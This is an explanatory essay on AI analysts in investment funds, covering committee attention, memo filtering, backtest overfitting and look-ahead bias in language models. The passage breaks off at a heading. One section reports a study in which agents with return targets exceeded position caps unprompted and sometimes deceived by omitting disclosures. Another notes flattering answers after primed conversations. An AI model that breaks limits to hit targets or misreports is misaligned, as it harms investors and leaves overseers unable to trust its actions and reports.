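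The general models in that study included GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. The difficulty the study found may outlast its scores, because what the models lacked was partly the investors' taste, which the investors struggled to put into words. The 84.7 percent score therefore measures agreement with Bridgewater's own investors. If those investors habitually overlook some kind of news, a model that learns from them will overlook it too and still score well.

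### Agents that break limits to reach a target

An agent can also do competent work while breaking the rules. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight language models in simulated jobs such as managing a portfolio, setting wages or advising customers. The models acted through software tools, so the researchers could check what each one did as well as what it wrote. Depending on the model, 8.5 to 40.6 percent of the actions broke a rule.

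Those totals are of little use for judging investment decisions, since portfolio management made up only 12 percent of the 828 cases. The results are more relevant for position limits, where each agent managed a portfolio with a cap on how much of a risky asset it could hold. None of the eight models exceeded the cap when a user explicitly asked for a trade that would do so. But when the agents had a return target and nobody asked them to break the rule, two models exceeded the cap in 92 and 94 percent of their actions, and two more did so in over 30 percent.

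The explicit request may have drawn the models' attention to the rule. Whatever the reason, a firm that tested its agent only by asking it to misbehave would have concluded that the agent was safe. Ling and colleagues also raised the performance target over 30 periods, and some agents that had complied at first began to break rules as the pressure grew. A fund in a drawdown that tells its agent to recover the losses would create similar conditions.

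Several of the eight models were small or already old when the study appeared in November 2026, and the stronger ones did better. GPT-5.4 broke explicit numerical rules in 3.5 percent of its actions across all the jobs, compared with 54.6 percent for the smallest model. A fund does not need to rely on the model to follow position limits, because a hard limit in the order software can block any trade that would exceed them.

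Misleading reports are harder to block than positions that exceed a cap. Ordinary code can compare a position with a cap, but it cannot easily detect that a report to the investment committee has left out the main risk. In the cases that tested for deception, 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's actions were deceptive, for example because it left out something it should have disclosed.

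## When analysis becomes cheap, does deciding become the bottleneck?

An investment committee can read only so many reports before its monthly meeting, however quickly AI analysts write them. The economist Herbert Simon argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it (reprinted in Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention*, 2015). An organization with more information than its people can absorb therefore has to ration their attention.

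In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. They define judgement as working out how much each possible outcome is worth. They argue that judgement becomes more valuable as predictions become cheaper, because people use more predictions and each one is useful only to someone who knows what is at stake.

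In the takeover bid for the furniture maker, an AI agent can estimate the chance that the deal will close. Buying was profitable on average only if that chance was above 87 percent, because the gain was $2 if the deal closed and the loss was $13 if it failed. But a fund whose clients would leave after one more bad month might treat the $13 loss as if it were $20, which raises the threshold to 20/22, or 91 percent. If the agent estimates 90 percent, an ordinary fund should buy and this one should not.

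*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) applies the argument to large institutions such as pension funds. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim consider the "finite bandwidth" of decision-makers a tighter constraint than data or models. They estimate that a chief investment officer can oversee perhaps 10 to 15 departments, and that an analyst can cover 10 to 20 stocks in depth. They built a system of 44 AI agents to do the analysis, and they conclude that such agents move the bottleneck from human bandwidth to human judgement. Bandwidth still matters, though, because judging a proposal properly takes up some of the decision-makers' limited time. The three co-founded a company, Altbridge, so they may have a commercial interest in the idea.

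### What kind of judgement is scarce?

People use "judgement" for at least three jobs: choosing goals, selecting among analyses and taking responsibility for the result. Analysis that is easy to produce adds much more to some of these jobs than to others.

In Ang and colleagues' trial run in March 2026, the client's policy called for expected volatility of 8 to 12 percent and a drawdown of no more than 25 percent. The agents chose a portfolio with expected volatility of 7.5 percent and a drawdown of 25.6 percent in a simulation of the years since 1996. Both misses were small, and the system's memo is meant to flag them for a committee to accept or reject. That decision depends on how much risk the client wants, so more analysis of markets will not settle it. But a committee makes it only once per portfolio, and it takes about as long with 2,000 research memos as with 20.

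Selecting among analyses takes more work with every memo, so it is the job that AI analysts are most likely to turn into a bottleneck.

Responsibility grows with the number of decisions. CFA Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Will Clarify What Asset Managers Are Paid For* (2026) describes a meeting with a client after several years of poor returns. The manager had to explain which assumptions had failed, when, and why the firm had kept to its process anyway. An AI system could draft that explanation, but the client needs a person to hold accountable for it. Understanding a decision well enough to answer for it later takes much longer than signing off on it, which can be done in little time, as the mistaken certificate at Knight Capital showed.

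### Choosing 20 memos out of 2,000

Suppose a committee can weigh 20 memos a week. Its human analysts used to write 20, of which 10 percent were good, so the committee saw two good ideas a week. An AI system now writes 2,000 memos a week, of which 2 percent, or 40, are good. But if the committee reads 20 of them at random, it will find an average of only 0.4 good ideas a week, down from two.

A filter that passes 90 percent of the good memos and 5 percent of the bad ones would let through 36 good memos and 98 bad ones, or 134 in total. If the committee reads 20 of those, it will find about 5.4 good ones. The table compares this filter with some alternatives.

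| Filter | Good memos passed | Bad memos passed | Good memos among the 20 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,960 | 0.4 |
| Passes 90% of good and 5% of bad | 36 | 98 | 5.4 |
| Passes 100% of good and 5% of bad | 40 | 98 | 5.8 |
| Passes 50% of good and 1% of bad | 20 | About 20 | 10.1 |

The last filter rejects half of the good ideas but still nearly doubles the number of good ones the committee sees. Because the committee has time for only 20 memos, it loses little when the filter rejects a good one and a lot when a bad one takes up a place. Writing more memos does not help. With 4,000 a week, the original filter would pass 268, and the 20 that the committee reads would still contain about 5.4 good ones.

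The filter also affects how good the committee appears to be. Suppose its members approve 80 percent of the good memos and 20 percent of the bad ones. Without a filter, only about 8 percent of the ideas they approve are good. With the original filter, about 60 percent are good, although the members are no better at telling good from bad. The filter has become the scarce resource, so a fund that spends its money on more memos or cleverer committee members may be improving the wrong part of the process.

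Checking the filter takes attention too. It rejects 1,866 memos a week, of which four are good. Someone who read 20 randomly chosen rejected memos a week would come across a good one about every 23 weeks. Real memos also aren't labelled good or bad, and some bad ideas will have excellent backtests by luck because the system tried so many.

Unlike a committee that chooses stocks one at a time, a quantitative fund can avoid part of this problem by approving rules instead of individual trades. Once Man Group's committee approves a model from the firm's AI system, for example, the model can keep trading for years without another meeting.

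### When extra bets help

Even a perfect filter helps less if the good ideas are all alike. Richard Grinold's fundamental law of active management, published in 1989, relates a manager's results to the number of different bets:

information ratio = skill per bet × √(number of independent bets a year)

The information ratio is the average annual return above a benchmark divided by the volatility of that difference. Skill per bet is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and the outcomes, where 0 means no skill and 1 means perfect foresight. A manager with a skill of 0.05 has an information ratio of 0.5 when making 100 independent bets a year and 1.0 when making 400.

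Even slight skill becomes valuable when a manager can apply it hundreds of times, which is the best argument for cheap analysis. But the benefit disappears if the extra bets are much worse than the old ones. If average skill falls from 0.05 to 0.02 when the manager goes from 100 bets to 400, the information ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With equal-sized bets, the manager gains only if average skill stays above 0.025.

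The bets also have to be independent. If N equal bets all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the formula becomes:

information ratio = skill per bet × √(N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

The table shows the result for a skill of 0.05.

| Number of bets | No correlation | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 1,600 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
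| Unlimited | No limit | 0.50 | 0.22 |

If the correlation between bets is just 0.01, an unlimited number of them gives the same information ratio as 100 independent bets. At a correlation of 0.05, a manager gains very little by going from 100 bets to 1,600.

AI analysts could easily produce correlated bets. If one language model writes all 2,000 memos and forecasts falling interest rates, hundreds of memos on different companies may depend on that forecast. Ang and colleagues worry that such shared errors could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". Rewriting a memo every day adds independent bets only if there is new information each day. So if five memos pass the filter and all recommend shorting housebuilders, the committee would probably do better to replace four of them with slightly weaker ideas about something else.

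### What happened when code became cheap

Software companies offer an early test of the bottleneck argument because programmers adopted AI quickly and their tools record each stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated change in output after developers adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

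| Stage | Output as a multiple of its earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which people still have to review and release what AI writes. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage of review shows how strong the effect is:

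output = (½ × analysis⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between analysis and review. The equal weights are an assumption, and analysis, review and output all start at 1. If review stays fixed, doubling the analysis raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited analysis raises it by only 26 percent. Doubling both analysis and review doubles output.

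Part of the gap between code and releases may have other causes, such as wordier code from AI tools or more improvements in each release. Demirer and colleagues also caution that their figures may not apply to other kinds of work. They found that the number of new apps rose in several app stores, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not discovered them yet. The second explanation would be another case of limited attention, this time among customers.

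*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reported a more encouraging result at one software company, whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, so at first glance review was not a bottleneck.

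But the company achieved this partly by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. That share fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgement become the bottleneck once AI makes writing code easy.

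The steady share of reversals could also mean that much of the old review was unnecessary. If so, the company was right to cut it and can use the attention it saved on harder cases. He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality, but they warn that reversals miss many defects and are a weak guide to whether the code will be easy to maintain. Their results are also closer to Demirer and colleagues' than they first appear, because both studies found large increases in pull requests and He and colleagues did not count releases.

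Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be looking less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on other changes. Yet the share of those other changes that got a formal human review stayed at about 80 percent. A firm that counted only completed reviews would have missed most of the decline.

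Adding an AI reviewer may not relieve the pressure either. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. But they may have adopted it because they were already overloaded, so it may still have helped.

A fund has more reason to worry about cursory review than a software company does. A faulty program often crashes within days, and the company can restore the old version. A fund may need years to tell a bad investment process from bad luck, and it can't reverse the losses.

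### Can models pick out what matters?

If models could reliably choose the best memos, the committee's limited attention would matter much less. The research group Epoch AI tested related skills by giving models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and grading the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met those standards on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

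This supports the claim that selection is harder to automate than analysis, but it is a small test at one organization, and its graders knew exactly what they wanted. Bridgewater found when it trained a model to choose news articles that some apparent failures of judgement come from not knowing the reader's taste, which a model can partly learn from examples.

Selection also happens within a single memo, because a model must select which figures to take from the files before it can value a company. OpenAI designed its GPT-6.2 Astra model partly for such work. In a test using real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5 percent of questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It got the rest wrong at least once, and a committee member doesn't know in advance which questions those are, so they have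 to check every answer.

This checking can use up much of the time that AI saves. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes a test with 100 tasks that took a human banker an average of five hours each. The bankers judged that 13 percent of the models' outputs needed light edits, 19 percent moderate changes and 41 percent a major rework, and that the remaining 27 percent were unusable. Suppose light edits take one hour, moderate changes two and a major rework four, and a banker needs half an hour to see that an output is unusable before spending five hours starting again. The average task would then take about 3.6 hours, so AI would save little more than a quarter of the total time, even though it produces the first draft almost instantly.

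The best model in that test was GPT-5.4, so the saving should be larger with newer models. But the bankers knew what a finished spreadsheet should look like. An investment thesis can be free of errors and still be a bad idea, and fixing its spreadsheet won't reveal that.

### Data, capital and room to trade

Deciding is the bottleneck only if better or faster decisions would raise a fund's profit more than any other improvement it could buy. Many quantitative managers would probably choose to improve something else.

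Amadeo Alentorn, who runs systematic equities at Jupiter Asset Management, would say the bottleneck is data and the money to use it. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, published in November 2026, he says that Jupiter has collected data live for 20 years. Its researchers therefore know which figures they would have had on any day in that period, which protects their backtests from look-ahead bias. Jupiter also has records of what its own trades cost, which no vendor sells. Alentorn's business manages $30 billion, so he benefits if investors believe that newcomers can't compete. In the same article, JP Morgan Asset Management says that AI-assisted coding and rented computing power have lowered barriers for new managers. Both could be right, since running one of the best funds can be expensive even if starting a fund is cheap.

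Other managers expect first-hand information to become the scarce input. CFA Institute's *When Analytical Tools Scale, First-Order Information Differentiates* (2026) argues that AI mostly processes information someone has already recorded. An investor who talks to a company's managers or notices a change in its operations may learn something before it appears in any dataset. This advantage is larger in private markets than in public ones, where news spreads almost instantly and the law restricts trading on private information.

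A shortage of computing power could limit how much analysis AI produces. CFA Institute's *Where AI Ends and Investment Judgment Begins* (2026) cites research suggesting that builders had started work on only a small fraction of the data centre capacity announced in the United States. It also cites an economic model in which output depends on computing power instead of labour once AI can do most work. But for a fund, the cost of a memo is still falling. OpenAI set the standard price of GPT-6.2 Astra 20 percent below its predecessor's. A chip shortage would ease the load on the investment committee, because fewer memos would reach it.

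A fund's own trades can also limit its profit, because larger orders push prices further against it. Suppose a strategy earns 5 percent a year on very small amounts of money, and every extra $100 million invested lowers that return by 1 percentage point. With $250 million, it earns 2.5 percent, or $6.25 million. With $400 million, it earns 1 percent, or $4 million. Once the strategy has $250 million, neither more capital nor a faster committee will increase its profit, so the fund needs a different idea to earn more.

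Chris Taylor, a researcher at a London trading firm, told Hedgeweek that AI agents cannot generate new ideas effectively. He believes their training data contains very few examples of good research on beating the market and a great many bad ones. If he is right, the memo example is too optimistic and research is still the bottleneck, because no filter or committee can find a new idea among 2,000 AI-written memos that contain none.

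The most important constraint therefore depends on the fund. A stock-picking firm with a backlog of promising memos probably needs more capacity to choose among them. A large quantitative fund that already manages as much money as it can trade needs new signals, while a small one may just need more money.

### If AI makes the choice too

Selection may not stay scarce for long. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in Epoch's October 2026 tests, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent against the group's standards. In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. If the two rounds were comparable, Fable closed about half of its remaining gap to 100 percent from one version to the next.

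The same model has also made a business decision. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects are coming up. It then went through public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The business had no customers to report at that point, so the choice may still turn out badly. But Mollick supplied only the goal and the limits, and the model made the kind of decision that the bottleneck argument reserves for people.

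A fund could hand over selection in the same way, and the filter in the memo example already does most of the selecting. The committee would then read its 20 memos mainly to check the system, or might stop reading them. If AI eventually selects better than people, human attention will no longer limit how many good ideas the fund can use.

A fund would still struggle to profit from a selection that everyone else can buy. Dan Morillo, a former head of stock research at the hedge fund Citadel, said in 2024 that AI "gives you the consensus" and that investors make money from the differences. If many funds use the same few models to choose among similar memos, they will tend to hold the same positions, as quantitative funds did in August 2007. Private data or unusual instructions could make one fund's choices differ, and people may be well placed to supply both.

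Handing over selection also leaves fewer people who know why the fund owns what it owns. Ang and colleagues warn that a committee may start to approve its AI system's memos without examining them. They suggest requiring the committee to record a response to every departure from the client's targets. That is easy with two departures, as in their trial run, but with 200 the committee would need a filter for those as well.

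## How can a firm tell a real finding from a lucky one?

An investment committee that approves a signal may wait years to learn whether it was right, because returns are so noisy. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of data to reach the usual threshold, a t-statistic of 2. Even then, about half of such strategies will fall short through bad luck.

The signal may also fade during the wait. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published signals. Average returns were 26 percent lower after the original data ended and 58 percent lower after publication. Luck in the original tests can explain at most 26 percentage points of the drop, and investors who copied the research probably caused much of the rest. On these figures, a signal that earned 6 percent a year in the original study would earn about 2.5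 percent after publication.

A backtest can simulate decades of trading in minutes, but that speed also lets a researcher try many strategies and keep whichever looks best.

### The best of many worthless strategies

Suppose a researcher tests worthless strategies, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Over five years, their measured ratios will scatter around zero with a standard error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. Each strategy has a 2.3 percent chance of a t-statistic above 2. If the researcher tests N independent strategies, the chance that at least one exceeds 2 is 1 − 0.977^N, which is 21 percent for 10 strategies and 90 percent for 100.

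The expected Sharpe ratio of the best one is approximately:

expected best = [0.423 × Z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))] / √T

Z(p) is the number of standard errors that a bell-curve variable stays below with probability p, and T is the number of years.

| Worthless strategies tested | Chance that at least one has a t-statistic above 2 | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 20 years of data |
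|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.1 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1.45 | 0.73 |

In a five-year backtest, a real strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 will usually score lower than the best of ten worthless ones. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) uses the formula to limit how many versions of a strategy a researcher should test. With five years of data, anyone who tries more than 45 independent versions should expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if none of them works.

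Two versions of the asset growth signal that differ only in how they treat banks will hold mostly the same stocks, so they count as little more than one independent trial. The 69,120 versions that Walter and colleagues built from a single signal amount to far fewer independent trials, though it is hard to say how many. An AI system that proposes unrelated ideas adds independent trials much faster than one that varies a single signal.

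### Correcting for the search

Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a correction. Their measure compares the winning strategy with the best result that luck alone should have produced:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + ¼ × (kurtosis − 1) × SR²) ]

SR is the winner's measured Sharpe ratio, SR₀ is the highest ratio expected from the same number of worthless trials, and n is the number of returns. Φ converts the result into a probability. Both ratios are per period, so a researcher using monthly returns divides the annual ratios by √12.

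Skew is negative when a strategy's extreme returns are mostly losses. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme returns are more common. These terms lower the score of a strategy that makes small, steady gains and occasionally loses heavily, because a few good years are weaker evidence that such a strategy works.

Take a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of monthly returns that follow a bell curve. Its score depends heavily on how many others the researcher tried:

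| Strategies tried | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 54% |

With a skew of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, the score falls from 78 percent to 74 percent. Both figures assume that the trials' ratios vary only by chance, whereas a firm would use the spread it observed. The score also differs from the chance that the strategy works, because that chance depends on how many of the ideas tried were any good.

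Harvey and Liu (2013) express the correction as a "haircut" to the reported Sharpe ratio. The simplest method multiplies the p-value, the chance that a worthless strategy would produce a result at least as extreme, by the number of tests, then converts the result back into a Sharpe ratio. After 100 tests on five years of data, a ratio of 1.0 shrinks to zero, 1.5 to about 0.8, and 2.5 only to about 2.1. A firm that halved every backtested ratio would therefore leave the first too high and the last too low.

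A third check tests the selection process. The researcher cuts the historical data into blocks, picks the strategy that did best in half of them, and looks up its rank in the other half. The researcher repeats this for every way of dividing the blocks and counts how often the winner ranks in the bottom half of the strategies. If all the strategies are worthless, this should happen about half the time. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course text, teaches readers to reject the result if the winner ranks there more than 5 percent of the time.

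### Do published signals replicate?

Academics face the same problem collectively, because hundreds of them search the same stock prices, and journals prefer to publish positive results. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, counted 316 published factors, characteristics that supposedly explain why some stocks earn more than others. They argued that most of the claimed findings were probably false and that a new factor should need a t-statistic above 3. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would take 36 years to reach a t-statistic of 3.

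The higher hurdle also rejects more real ideas. Suppose a fund has 16 years of data on 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are real and have a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. With a hurdle of 2, about 25 real ideas and 22 worthless ones pass. With a hurdle of 3, about eight real ideas and one worthless one pass. Most of the ideas that pass the higher hurdle are real, but the fund has rejected about 42 of its 50 real ideas.

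Later studies disagree about how reliable the published findings are. *Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020) rebuilt 452 signals, giving little weight to tiny companies, and found that 65 percent missed even the ordinary hurdle for statistical significance. *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) instead followed the original methods and found that 98 percent of the 161 signals that had been clearly significant were significant again.

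*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) estimates all the factors together. The starting assumption is that each factor earns no extra return. Each estimate then draws on the results for similar factors, so a large family of related findings counts as evidence that they are real instead of as a warning that they were lucky. By this method, about 82 percent of American factors replicated, and most also worked in data from other countries. Kelly and Pedersen both had positions at AQR, which trades on such factors.

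These results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies define "replicate" differently. The original calculations were mostly done honestly, but many of the profits came from companies too small for a large fund to trade. The 82 percent is also little reassurance to a fund judging its own discoveries. A new signal from an AI system has passed only the search that produced it, without the scrutiny from rival researchers and the tests in other countries that published factors have survived.

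### Language models that have read the ending

A language model can produce a misleading backtest on the first try, because its training data may describe what happened after the date being tested. In July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose as much as 318 percent the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 model only the company's name, its ticker and the date, and asked whether the shares rose or fell. The model gave "up" a probability of 99.99 percent. A backtest that showed the model the original headline would have counted this answer as a successful forecast.

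Gao and colleagues tested whether a model's reading of news headlines predicted returns better where the model seemed to remember the outcome. They measured recall for each company and date as the probability the model put on "up" or "down" instead of "unknown". On average, when the model rated a headline one step more positive on a three-step scale, the next day's return was 0.21 percentage points higher. This effect grew by 0.067 points, or about a third, where recall was one standard deviation stronger.

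After the model's training data ended in December 2023, recall fell almost to zero and the extra effect was no longer detectable. This fits their explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), a presentation of the same work, lists only 7,568 headlines after the cutoff, compared with 91,357 before it. Recall also varied so little after the cutoff that the later test had little chance of finding an effect.

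How a person words a request can make the bias worse. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, asked GPT-4o mini to score the tone of companies' earnings calls, then bought the stocks with the highest scores and shorted those with the lowest. In half of the requests, they added a sentence explaining that the score would help predict stock returns.

| Period | Monthly return, purpose hidden | Monthly return, purpose stated |
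|---|---|---|
| Before the model's cutoff | 1.07% | 1.55% |
| After the cutoff | 2.24% | 2.27% |

The added sentence improved returns only in the period covered by the model's training data. Correcting for multiple testing would not catch this, because the researcher ran just one test. The scores seem to contain real information, since both versions made money after the training cutoff, but that period lasted only 15 months.

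Researchers disagree about how much of a typical backtest's performance comes from the model's memory of later events. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text available at each date and concluded that look-ahead bias was modest when predicting returns from news. A follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 for a portfolio based on a date-limited model, compared with 1.76 for one based on a conventional model. It attributes the gap partly to look-ahead bias and partly to the conventional model being more capable.

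Li, Wang and Ma (2026) found a much larger effect in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*. One model's average backtest return fell by 67 percent after they suppressed its memory. But they tested five of the most famous companies in the world between 2010 and 2020, a period that models' training data covers heavily. A model has probably memorized much less about a small furniture maker, so a backtest on thousands of ordinary companies should be less distorted by memory.

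### Keeping the future out

Telling the model to forget later events does not work. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether American economic growth would exceed 2.5 percent in each quarter. It was right 97.6 percent of the time before 2010 and 98.0 percent afterwards. In the few quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40 percent of the time.

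Even with names and dates hidden, a model may still use what it memorized about a company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from an earnings call by Ethan Allen, a furniture maker. The remaining text was mostly generic talk of production bottlenecks and order backlogs, yet GPT-4o identified the company, quarter and year. It also recognized every anonymized call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Other researchers they cite found that anonymized text predicted returns about as well as the original or better, so hiding names may sacrifice little predictive accuracy.

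Li and colleagues instead subtract the memory while the model is writing. They run the model once with the financial data and once with only the company, the date and a prompt designed to trigger recall. At each word, they combine the two sets of scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

The penalty α rises when the model is unusually confident about a particular date and falls to zero when it has memorized nothing specific. Across 11 models, the correlation between their backtest ranking and their 2025 ranking rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The gain is modest, and the method requires the model's internal scores, which sellers of closed models often withhold.

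A cleaner solution is to use a model trained only on text from before the test period. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a series of models with a cutoff at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. Portfolios based on them performed almost as well as portfolios based on models without this restriction. But the largest has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. It averaged 58 percent on a set of reasoning tests, compared with 69 percent for an ordinary model of similar size. A fund that wants to use a leading model can't learn much about it by backtesting a far weaker one.

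Even with a perfect model of this kind, a backtest can still use technology from the future. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, point out that researchers did not publish the design behind modern language models until 2017. A backtest that gives a fund such a model in 2013 therefore simulates a technology that no investor had.

That leaves data from after the model's cutoff, which is clean but scarce. If the model's training data ended a year ago, the firm has one year of clean returns. Over one year, a strategy with an excellent Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected t-statistic of only 1. When the firm upgrades to a newer model, the cutoff moves forward and the firm loses most of that year.

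Koijen and Levy get more evidence from a short period by testing AI systems live on more than 2,000 earnings announcements a quarter. Each system reads an announcement and estimates how the share price will react. Combined with the usual measure of how far earnings beat forecasts, these estimates explained 11 to 16 percent of the variation in returns, and up to about 19 percent after the researchers let a system build up its own rulebook. This is a good test of whether a model can interpret company news, but it doesn't establish that a fund could profit, since the price may move before the fund can trade.

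Some tasks need none of these precautions. To identify them, Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether knowing what happened later would change an analyst's answer. A model can safely count the factories that the furniture maker closed in 2007, but asking it whether the closures sounded worrying is risky because its training data covers 2008. A firm can also use the model to extract such facts and a conventional regression to make the forecast, but Ang and colleagues warn that properly backtested components do not protect a system if a language model still interprets their results.

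### What a reviewer can add

A human reviewer can start by asking how many strategies the researcher tried. Researchers rarely remember, and they tend to leave out the ones they abandoned early. An AI agent's trials are easier to count. If the agent can reach historical data only through a program that logs every backtest, the count does not depend on what the agent reports. The log will still miss trials that other people ran. For example, an agent that proposes asset growth as a signal draws on papers showing that it worked, so a backtest on the decades those papers covered adds almost no evidence.

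The reviewer can also ask for an economic reason why a finding should hold. In the example with 1,000 ideas, one in 20 was real, and about 54 percent of those that passed the hurdle of 2 were real. If the firm tested only ideas with a good economic reason behind them, and one in five of those was real, the figure would rise to 85 percent. Requiring a good reason can therefore raise the share of real findings as much as a much stricter statistical test would.

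But it is easy to supply a reason after seeing the result. If fast-growing companies earn low returns, one can say that their managers waste money on expansion; if they earn high returns, one can say that they had better opportunities and investors were slow to notice. A language model can write a fluent page supporting either explanation, with references, and a reviewer who sees only the page that matches the backtest will probably find it convincing. Man Group's rule that an agent must state its hypothesis first and may not reverse it prevents the agent from fitting the explanation to the result, but the agent can still choose hypotheses already known to have succeeded.

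Reviewers can introduce the bias themselves. Cao, Jiang and Xu asked a model to score an earnings call after a short exchange about whether sentiment predicts stock returns. The request did not mention returns, but the scores shifted about as much as when it did. Someone who discusses a strategy with an AI analyst and then asks it to rate the evidence in the same conversation may get a flattering answer. A new session that contains only the document and the question is safer.

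A reviewer's strongest demand is for fresh data, such as another country's stocks or a period that the researcher set aside before starting. Researchers often skip the basic version of this, which is to separate earlier data from later data. Xia and colleagues examined 80 trading systems and found this separation reported for only 50.

Fresh data also becomes less reliable as a test each time a firm uses it to choose between strategies. If a committee tests 20 worthless strategies on the same untouched year and approves the best, it should expect that strategy to show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 by luck. The committee has then repeated the original mistake with a shorter backtest, and it will have to wait another year for unused data.

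## Can AI systems usefully supervise other AI analysts?

If AI analysts write 2,000 memos a week and an investment committee has time for 20, a second AI system could check the other 1,980. An AI supervisor is a system that reviews, scores, challenges or blocks the work of an AI analyst. Its main advantage is that it saves experts' time. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) used language models for most of its grading because human experts needed tens of hours to grade each AI-written investment report.

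### Critics, judges and vetoes

Suppose an AI analyst writes a memo recommending that a fund buy $200,000 of shares in the furniture maker. A critic looks for problems in the memo, such as a debt figure from the wrong year, but decides nothing. A judge scores, accepts or rejects the memo. In a debate, one AI system argues for the purchase and another against it, and a judge, who may be a person, picks the winner. The fund can also have several judges vote, hoping that the majority will be more reliable than any one of them. A risk agent with a veto can block the purchase, for instance because the fund already owns too many housing stocks.

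A veto may preserve an AI agent's caution better than negotiation does, because an agent with a veto does not have to compromise. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired AI agents with different appetites for risk in a foraging game, where the result depended on the midpoint of their two choices. The cautious agents moved further toward their partners than the bold agents did, whereas among people playing the same game, the bolder partner moved further. The researchers tested only one model, Llama 3.3, and set its attitudes to risk through instructions, so other agents may behave differently.

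### A committee of 44 agents

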